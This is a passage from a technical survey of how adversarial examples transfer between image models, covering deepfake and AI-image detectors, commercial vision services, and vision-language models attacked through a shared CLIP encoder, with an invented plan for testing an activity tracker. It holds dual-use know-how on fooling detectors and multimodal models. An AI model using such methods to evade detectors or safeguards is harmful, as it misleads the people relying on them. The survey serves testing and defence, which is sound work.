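These effects are large compared with the average success rate over all pairs, which was only 7.21 percent with AutoAttack and 19.52 percent with the margin attack. They support Sah and Ghasemzadeh's view that overlap makes transfer more likely. But shared training images added the least with AutoAttack and nearly the most with the margin attack, so the results do not support a general rule that similar data matters most. A shared architecture, which is not on Sah and Ghasemzadeh's list, added the most with AutoAttack.

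The gain from architecture partly reflects shared weights. In 40 of the 90 combinations, the source and target also had the same pretraining, so two detectors with the same architecture had started from the same pretrained weights. But in most of the comparisons behind the gain from pretraining, the detectors had different architectures, so they could not have started from the same weights, although they had learned from the same pretraining images.

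Overlapping training data did not always increase transfer by the same amount. With the margin attack, attacks transferred between detectors trained on all four kinds of manipulation and the face-editing detectors only 13 to 14 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the other three kinds. The face-editing detectors separated edited faces from real ones almost perfectly, so they may have relied on an easy cue that a detector trained on all four kinds does not need.

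The experiment has one detector for each combination of attributes, so it cannot show how well attacks transfer when all attributes match, or how much the gains would vary if the researchers retrained the detectors with different random seeds.

Mamede and colleagues found that neither transformers nor convolutional networks had a consistent advantage. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023), Li, Domico and colleagues found that a plain transformer was both the best source and the hardest target among six image classifiers. They trained only a new final layer on each pretrained network, whereas Mamede and colleagues retrained whole networks, which may have reduced the difference between architectures.

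### Why the ranking could depend on the attack

Mamede and colleagues suggest that two detectors can be similar in different ways, and that each attack exploits a different similarity. Networks with the same architecture may react similarly to fine changes in the input even if they were trained on different images, while networks with the same training data may rely on the same cues even if their architectures differ.

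The random transformations could explain why the margin attack depends more on data. One of the transformers divides its 224-by-224-pixel input into a fixed grid of 16-pixel squares. A perturbation that lines up with this grid might also work on another detector with the same grid. But the margin attack shifts the image by up to 3 percent, or almost 7 pixels, so a perturbation that depends on exact alignment would often fail. The attack therefore needs a pattern that works wherever the face is, and such a pattern is more likely to be a cue that detectors learn from their data. Crawford and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since standard adversarial examples survived random transformations far more often than examples designed to exploit one model's flaws.

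This explanation is untested. The researchers did not compare the detectors' gradients, and the two attacks also differ in their loss functions and in how far they push inputs past the decision threshold. Running the margin attack without the transformations would show whether they cause the change in ranking.

### One public encoder behind many models

Many developers train only a small classifier on top of a public encoder and leave the encoder's weights unchanged, so the source and target can share almost all their weights. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of this kind, built to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images, in *Backbone is All You Need*. Their attacker has the encoder but not the classifier, so they train a substitute classifier on the same encoder and attack the combined model.

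The attack fooled a CLIP-based detector on every image that the detector had previously labelled correctly. The success rate was still 96 percent when the attacker had only 100 real and 100 generated images from the detector's training set and did not know how the developer had cropped, blurred or compressed images during training. It fell to 70 percent when the attacker also had to use a different dataset, so the training data still mattered even with a shared encoder.

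Changing the encoder reduced success further. Attacks transferred about 56 percent of the time between detectors based on the public encoders CLIP and Swin, but only 8 to 10 percent of the time to a detector based on DINOv2, also a public encoder. The DINOv2 detector was also harder to fool directly, with white-box attacks succeeding 62 percent of the time, so its robustness explains part of the low transfer.

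In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied 352 image classifiers built on 21 public encoders. Their simplest attack uses only the encoder and changes an image until its features point in a different direction from the original ones. They concluded that having the encoder's weights was about as useful as knowing all the other details of how the developer trained the classifier. However, the attacker who knew those details also started from the same encoder, so the comparison shows that the details added little to the encoder, not that they could replace it.

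The simple attack was less effective in Musso and colleagues' tests, fooling the CLIP-based detector only half the time. Moving an image's features away from their original position does not necessarily move them across the boundary between "real" and "generated". A substitute classifier gives the attacker an estimate of where that boundary lies.

Developers can weaken these attacks by retraining the whole network. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks from source models worked much less well on fully retrained classifiers than on classifiers with only new final layers, and the same was true of the EEG models. In the deepfake experiment, however, pretraining still made a difference of up to 21 points after full retraining.

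A shared encoder can also make models that write captions, not just those that choose a label, vulnerable to attack. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets models that combine an image encoder with a language model, and distorts the encoder's output without using the language model. When LLaVA, an open captioning model, used the same CLIP encoder as the attacker, its score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 to 3.7.

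Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, which had other encoders, lost only about 7 points each, even though the researchers doubled the budget. MiniGPT-4 also had a different encoder, but its score fell from 96.7 to 55.2.

Mei and colleagues also tested FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP's encoder. Attacks computed on ordinary CLIP lowered the score of a LLaVA model with FARE only from 102.4 to 100.4, while attacks computed on FARE lowered the score of the ordinary LLaVA model from 115.5 to 38.7. Although the two encoders have the same architecture and a common origin, attacks transferred much better from FARE to CLIP than the reverse.

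### Average transfer and the best of many attempts

An average over sources describes an attacker who picks one detector at random. Mamede and colleagues also tested whether at least one source in a pool could fool the target on a given image. They first used all 59 other detectors as the pool, and then a restricted pool that excluded any detector that had the target's architecture or was trained on all of the target's manipulated images.

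| Success rate, averaged over targets | AutoAttack | Margin attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, on average | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best example from all other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best example from the restricted pool | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

Using all 59 sources and both attacks produces 118 altered versions of each image, and the pool succeeds if any one of them does. If each source had an independent 7.21 percent chance of success, at least one of the 59 would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The pool can therefore score high even if transfer from every source in it is weak.

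The pool figures are upper bounds, because the researchers used the target's outputs to find the example that worked. An attacker who can submit every version and see the results could match these figures, but one with only a single attempt would usually do much worse without another way to choose the right source for each image.

Some of these successes may also have little to do with shared features. Most of the detectors were trained on one kind of manipulation, but the test images covered all four kinds. A detector may have labelled an unfamiliar kind of image correctly by only a narrow margin, and one of 118 small changes could easily reverse that label. Testing 118 random perturbations of the same size would show how often this happens.

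The restricted pool does not show that attacks transfer without overlap, because half of its sources had the same pretraining as the target and all of them were trained on the same real photographs as the target. When the target was trained on all four kinds of manipulation, every source had also been trained on some of the same manipulated data. A stricter test would also exclude sources with the target's pretraining and would train the source and target on different real photographs.

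### What secrecy protects

Keeping the architecture and training data secret makes an attack harder, because the attacker may choose a poorly matched source. But a low success rate from one source, or a low average across many, doesn't show that the target is robust. In the restricted pool, the attacker had neither the target's architecture nor its full training data, yet at least one adversarial example worked for almost two-thirds of the images. As Cong and colleagues point out for EEG models, a single public encoder can create the same weakness in many private systems, so secrecy protects only the parts each developer added.

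An attacker can also combine several source models in advance instead of testing many examples on the target. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) computed perturbations on seven detectors of AI-generated images at once. The study measured the relative fall in a detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a generated image as more suspicious than a real one.

How well attacks computed on a single detector transferred depended heavily on the encoder. At a budget of 8/255, an attack on one of the three CLIP-based detectors reduced AUROC by 73 to 96 percent on the other two, but by only 2 to 33 percent on the four detectors without CLIP. The combined attack reduced the AUROC of nine detectors outside the group by 9 to 63 percent. Three of the nine fell by about 10 percent or less, which is weak evidence of transfer because random noise reduced the AUROC of the original seven detectors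 by 10 to 16 percent, depending on the budget.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the combined attack on two commercial detectors whose designs are secret. Sightengine's detector recognised 33 of 50 generated images before the attack and none after it. Hive's went from 30 to 22. The samples are small, but they show that secrecy alone did not protect Sightengine's detector. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) similarly reports that detectors for images from diffusion models remain highly vulnerable when the attacker does not know their training data or method.

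### Adversarial training on familiar and unfamiliar images

Developers who cannot rely on secrecy may turn to adversarial training. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested whether this training still helps when the attacker's model or images differ from the defender's. DUMB is an earlier framework for describing such mismatches. The researchers trained five detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset, with and without adversarial examples, and attacked images from that dataset and a second one, Celeb-DF.

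| Training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| With one attack, computed on the same design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| With one attack, computed on several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| With three attacks, computed on several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

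The figures are average success rates over three attacks at a budget of 9/255. "Design" refers to whether the attacker's source is the same type of detector as the target. On familiar images, adversarial training greatly reduced the success rate, and training on examples from several designs protected much better against attacks from other designs. On Celeb-DF, adversarial training made little difference and often raised the success rate slightly. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had adapted too closely to the adversarial examples in their training data.

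The study's term "cross-dataset" for the Celeb-DF tests can be misleading, because only the attacked images came from another dataset. All the source and target detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between detectors trained on different data.

The success rates on Celeb-DF also include images that the detectors would have mislabelled without any attack. The ordinary detectors had an average AUROC of about 80 percent on that dataset, which suggests that they mislabelled at least a quarter of the images before any attack. The strongest attack fooled ordinary detectors 99.6 percent of the time on familiar images but only 65.1 percent on Celeb-DF, which is hard to explain because the attacker had the target model itself in both cases.

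The low rates on familiar images may understate the risk, because the attacker always used ordinarily trained detectors as sources. An attacker who expects the target to be adversarially trained could train the source the same way, which made attacks transfer better in Jiang and Chen's tests. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that this effect is strongest when the target is also adversarially trained.

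## Choosing a source model when the target is only partly known

An attacker usually knows some things about a target and has to guess the rest. The choice of source model then depends on which attributes the attacker can match and how much each mismatch reduces transfer.

### Describing what the attacker knows

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) introduced the FAIL model in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. It describes an attacker along four dimensions: which input features they know about (F), what they know about the learning algorithm (A), which training instances they have (I), and which features they can change, called leverage (L). The first three resemble the division of knowledge that Demontis and colleagues used, while leverage limits what the attacker can do. For example, an attacker might know a tracker's filter settings exactly but be able to disturb the signal only at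 the sensor.

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for comparing how the source and target models were trained. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, which is the share of training examples in each class. The two models can match or differ on each of these, which gives eight cases.

Alecci and colleagues collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they trained three architectures on each search engine's photographs at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which produced 24 models. They then attacked every model with adversarial examples computed on every other model.

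Attacks worked much better when the source and target architectures matched, and most of them nearly failed when the architectures differed. Tests on the 60 deepfake detectors showed a similar result for one of the two attacks used. When the architectures differed, simple edits that use no model, such as covering part of the picture with a black square, often did better than the optimised attacks. The attacks were allowed large pixel changes, up to 30 percent of the full range, so some may have succeeded by damaging the picture.

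When a target had been trained on four times as many dogs as cats, attacks could easily make it call a cat a dog, whatever the class balance of the source's data, but making it call a dog a cat was very hard. A model trained mostly on dogs probably leans towards "dog" when unsure, which is a weakness of the target rather than something it shares with the source.

The evidence on dataset source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks from Bing-trained to Google-trained models had a different success rate from attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so this comparison does not show how much a mismatch lowers the success rate.

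They also concluded that simple source models are not always best, contrary to Demontis and colleagues. But ResNet, which they named the most effective source, had the fewest parameters of the three architectures by their own count.

### Sharing only some data or some labels

Many studies describe their attacker as knowing nothing about the target, yet train the source model on the target's own data, with the same set of labels. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) objected to this in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, arguing that a company is more likely to publish the type of model it uses than its labelled data. They give the example of a hospital system that rates pain from facial expressions. A patient trying to obtain drugs could photograph faces, but could not query the system and would not know which pain scale it uses.

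Richards and colleagues varied how much the source and target models overlapped in both data and classes. They gave both models the same architecture and equal amounts of data, and ran untargeted attacks. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes shared by both models.

| Image collection | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared data |
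|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing more data clearly helped on the two larger collections, but neither shared data nor shared classes helped on all four. On the larger collections, results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes. Such variation is unsurprising if the models share only two classes, since two breeds of dog are easier to confuse than a dog and a ship. Two of Sah and Ghasemzadeh's three dataset pairs had the same complication.

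To make the outcome more predictable, Richards and colleagues modified the attack. At each step it hides a random selection of the source's labels, computes a perturbation, and averages the result over 100 such selections. The perturbation then cannot depend on any one label that the target may lack. With this attack, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on success, which rose with the amount of shared data.

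They suggest running it with no shared data and few shared classes to estimate the least an attacker could achieve. But every source model in these experiments shared the target's architecture, so an attacker who guesses the architecture wrong could do worse than this estimate.

### Four commercial image services

An attacker targeting a commercial service knows neither its training data nor its architecture. Mao, Fu and colleagues tested transfer attacks on services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun) in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022). The tasks were recognising objects from ten classes and classifying faces as male or female. Google's service did not offer the face task.

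The study's main source models were ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining. The researchers trained them on ordinary images, randomly distorted images, or adversarial examples. They combined the sources with nine attacks and altered the same 200 images in each setting.

Scoring the answers was difficult because a service may label a baseball "sports" and "sphere" as well as "baseball". Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class and ignored answers below a confidence threshold. They then measured two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of altered images for which the service gave no acceptable label. The matching rate is the share for which it gave the same wrong label as the source model. Both are shares of all the images sent, so they can include mistakes the service would have made without the alterations.

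| Service | Average misclassification rate | Average matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

To separate the effects of the source's properties, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the success rate by adding a term for each property. For example, the predicted misclassification rate on Google's service starts at 23.5 percent for the reference attack. Using the single-step attack adds 7.3 points and pretraining the source subtracts 1.8, giving 29.0 percent.

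The target service alone accounted for 64.5 percent of the variation in misclassification. Adding the source's pretraining and type of training data raised this to only 65.6 percent, while adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9 percent. Deeper ResNet sources did no better than shallow ones on objects. Among VGG sources, those of middle depth did best.

Pretraining had mixed effects on transfer, even though it made the source models about 5 percent more accurate and so might have been expected to make them more like the services. On objects, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. On faces, it raised the success rate by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 points for men. Mao and colleagues concluded that "similarity" between models is hard to define. They suggested that pretraining improves a model's representation of each class without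 aligning its class boundaries with those of the service.

The researchers also used pretraining differently in the two tasks. They retrained only the final layer of the pretrained networks for objects but the whole network for faces, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the misclassification rate. They changed every pixel value at random by plus or minus 0.1 and kept the first pattern that fooled the source. This used no gradient, yet it produced misclassification rates of 39.1 percent on Google, 36.7 on Baidu, 25.4 on Aliyun and 16.5 on AWS, all above the averages in the table. Across the optimised attacks, misclassification was also strongly correlated with the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The rate may therefore largely measure sensitivity to noise. The matching rate is better evidence that the models share something, and pretraining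 improved it slightly on objects.

Later tests on deployed services have also given uneven results, as the combined attack by Eddoubi and colleagues did on two commercial detectors. Alecci and colleagues began their project after they tried to attack the services of large IT companies and found they had no basis for choosing training data.

### Measuring similarity on a hundred images

A tester with access to both models can measure their overlap. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, does this with sensitivity maps. For each pixel value in an image, the map records +1 if raising the value would clearly increase the loss, −1 if it would clearly reduce the loss, and 0 if the change would have almost no effect. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images that all the systems label correctly. Unlike the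 ordinary cosine between gradients, this measure ignores the size of each gradient value.

For instance, if two models' maps of a four-pixel image are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 0), their cosine similarity is 2 / (√2 × √3), or about 0.82.

This similarity measure needs the input gradients of both models, so an outside attacker cannot compute it for a secret target. A second version handles purifiers, which clean an image before the classifier sees it and often have no usable gradient. It adds random noise to the image and records which pixels of the cleaned image still change. This needs the purifier's output, which a service would not normally reveal. The second version also treats two purifiers as more similar when they suppress the same pixels, so two that smooth away most of an image may score highly even if their remaining weak points differ.

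The similarity measure separates groups of models well. Among eight classifiers, similarity was near zero unless both models in a pair were adversarially trained, and attacks transferred best between adversarially trained models. The main comparison is between two grids of results, without a correlation coefficient to show how well similarity predicts transfer for an individual pair.

The match between similarity and transfer also depends on how one measures transfer. At a budget of 4/255, attacks between adversarially trained classifiers succeeded 5.8 percent of the time on average. Attacks from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to an ordinary one succeeded 5.6 percent of the time, although such pairs had almost no similarity. The difference appears only after dividing by the white-box success rate, which was 14 to 42 percent for the adversarially trained models and 100 percent for the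 ordinary one.

The same experiments show how much a large perturbation budget can inflate transfer. The strongest attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 71.9 percent of the time at a budget of 16/255, but 14.3 percent of the time at 4/255. At 16/255, it made them output a chosen label 11.7 percent of the time.

### Are adversarially trained models better sources?

Two large studies seem to disagree on whether robust source models produce attacks that transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) reports that adversarially trained sources do. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found no clear link between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transfer.

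The findings only partly disagree, because the second compares only sources that already have a defence. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten such models, from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack other defended models. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks. With only ten sources, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so a moderate link remains possible.

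Both studies also compared defended sources with ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* used one attack, with four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each with and without adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues used nine attacks and 181 models, including many published defences. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average. For *Defense That Attacks*, this loss is the targets' average accuracy on unaltered images minus the reported accuracy under attack.

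| Source and target | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 45 | 33 | 71 |
| Defended to ordinary | 52 | 8 | 21 |
| Ordinary to defended | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Defended to defended | 51 | 4 | 9 |

The defended sources in Fenaux and colleagues' study are those of median robustness. In both studies, a defended source works better against a defended target. Against ordinary targets, defended sources were slightly better in one study and far worse in the other.

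The perturbation budget is a likely reason. Adversarially trained models rely more on visible shapes, such as an animal's head and legs, and a perturbation must be fairly large to disturb those. The source models in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of only 2/255, while the attack could make changes of 16/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a basic attack computed on a robust model fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5 percent of the time at 16/255, which is consistent with this explanation. Testing both studies' source models at both budgets would show whether the budget is the reason.

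Even in *Defense That Attacks*, an ordinary source sometimes did better than an adversarially trained one against an ordinary target of the same architecture family. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5 percent, while those from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 cut it to 12.0 percent. With MobileNets, the adversarially trained source did better, leaving the target with 11 percent accuracy compared with 21 percent for the ordinary source. An attacker who knows the target's family and expects no defence would therefore do well to start with another model from that family, trying both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

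### When disclosing a defence helps the attacker

Since a matching source works better, an attacker benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game. The defender deploys an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended source. For one gradient attack on ImageNet, the target's error rates were:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
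|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended source | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces which model they will use, the attacker picks the source model that works better against it. The defender then does best by choosing the defended model, which has an error rate of 36.41 percent under that attack.

A defender who keeps the choice secret can randomise. Let q be the probability of deploying the ordinary model. The defender wants both sources to do equally well, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them:

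58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07 percent. Disclosure costs the defender 0.34 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, disclosing the defence made no difference for the same attack. The defended source caused slightly more errors on ordinary targets (29.82 percent) than on defended ones (29.47 percent), so the defender had no reason to deploy the ordinary model. Disclosing a defence helps the attacker in this game only if the defender would otherwise gain by sometimes leaving it out.

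Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not help on CIFAR-10.

These losses are small because the attacker in the game reasons perfectly about a secretive defender. Secrecy helps the defender more when the attacker wrongly assumes that the target is undefended. In the ImageNet example, that mistake lowers the error rate from 36.41 to 30.01 percent, and on CIFAR-10 from 29.47 to 15.68 percent. Researchers often make the same mistake when they test defended models only with ordinary source models. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that this can understate the damage on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 3.7.

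The defender in the game does not need to hide everything. If the defender published the value of q and kept only the outcome of the draw secret, an attacker who reasons perfectly would gain nothing.

### A test plan for a partly known tracker

Suppose a manufacturer hires a tester to attack its activity tracker. The tester knows which accelerometer the tracker contains and that people wear it on the right wrist, but not whose recordings trained the model or how it filters the signal. This example is invented.

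The tester matches the source model to the known attributes of the target. For example, thirty volunteers wear the same accelerometer on the right wrist, in the same orientation, so that a perturbation along one axis corresponds to the same physical direction in both models' inputs.

The tester varies the unknown attributes, building nine source models from three groups of ten volunteers and three filter settings (none, 20 Hz and 5 Hz). The tester adds each perturbation before the filter and computes it on all nine models at once, so that it cannot depend on one group's gait or on frequencies that one of the filters removes. GRAW dealt similarly with unknown Wi-Fi windows.

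Before the real test, the tester leaves out one group and one filter, computes adversarial examples on the four models that have neither, and tries them on the model that has both. Repeating this for all nine combinations of group and filter gives a rough estimate of how well examples will transfer to a target with unfamiliar users and an unfamiliar filter.

To find out whether success comes from a shared attribute, the tester needs source models that lack it. The volunteers therefore also wear the same accelerometer on the left ankle and a different one on the right wrist. This gives two more sets of nine models with the same people, filters and architecture.

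The tester then alters 1,000 wrist recordings that the target labels correctly, none of them of walking, and tries to make it answer "walking":

| What the tester submits | Target answers "walking" |
|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 4% |
| Examples from the fully matched sources | 38% |
| Examples from sources with another accelerometer | 35% |
| Examples from sources worn on the ankle | 11% |

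Sharing the placement adds 27 points here, while sharing the accelerometer adds 3, which could be chance. The noise should match the adversarial perturbations in largest change and Euclidean length, since Mao and colleagues found that length alone can produce many errors.

The result could have other explanations. The ankle examples might be weak attacks in general, so the tester checks that they fool their own source models as often as the matched examples do. "Walking" might be the target's default output for strange input, so the tester repeats the experiment with "sitting" as the wanted label. The tester also regroups the volunteers and retrains the models to see how much the results depend on one split.

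The tester should also choose the sources before seeing the target's outputs. Trying each set separately and reporting the best one for each recording would give an upper bound, as it did for the deepfake detectors.

### Testing from the defender's side

The manufacturer can run a harder test than any outsider because it knows its own users and filter. It can list everything the tracker has in common with public systems: the accelerometer, the placement, any public recordings or pretrained encoder, the architecture, and the code that filters and scales the signal. It can then build a source model that matches the whole list and attack the tracker with adversarial examples made on that model.

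Changing one item at a time shows which ones matter. If attack success falls sharply when the source has a different encoder, replacing or fully retraining the tracker's encoder may be worthwhile. If success hardly changes when the source has a different filter, keeping the filter secret provides very little protection. Fenaux and colleagues' results are a reason to include both ordinary and adversarially trained sources each time, at both small and large budgets.

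The manufacturer also has the tracker's gradients, so it can check whether the most successful sources are those whose gradients align best with the tracker's. If attacks succeed whichever item on the list changes, the tracker may be fragile, as the random forests were on handwritten digits, or it may share something with the sources that isn't on the list.
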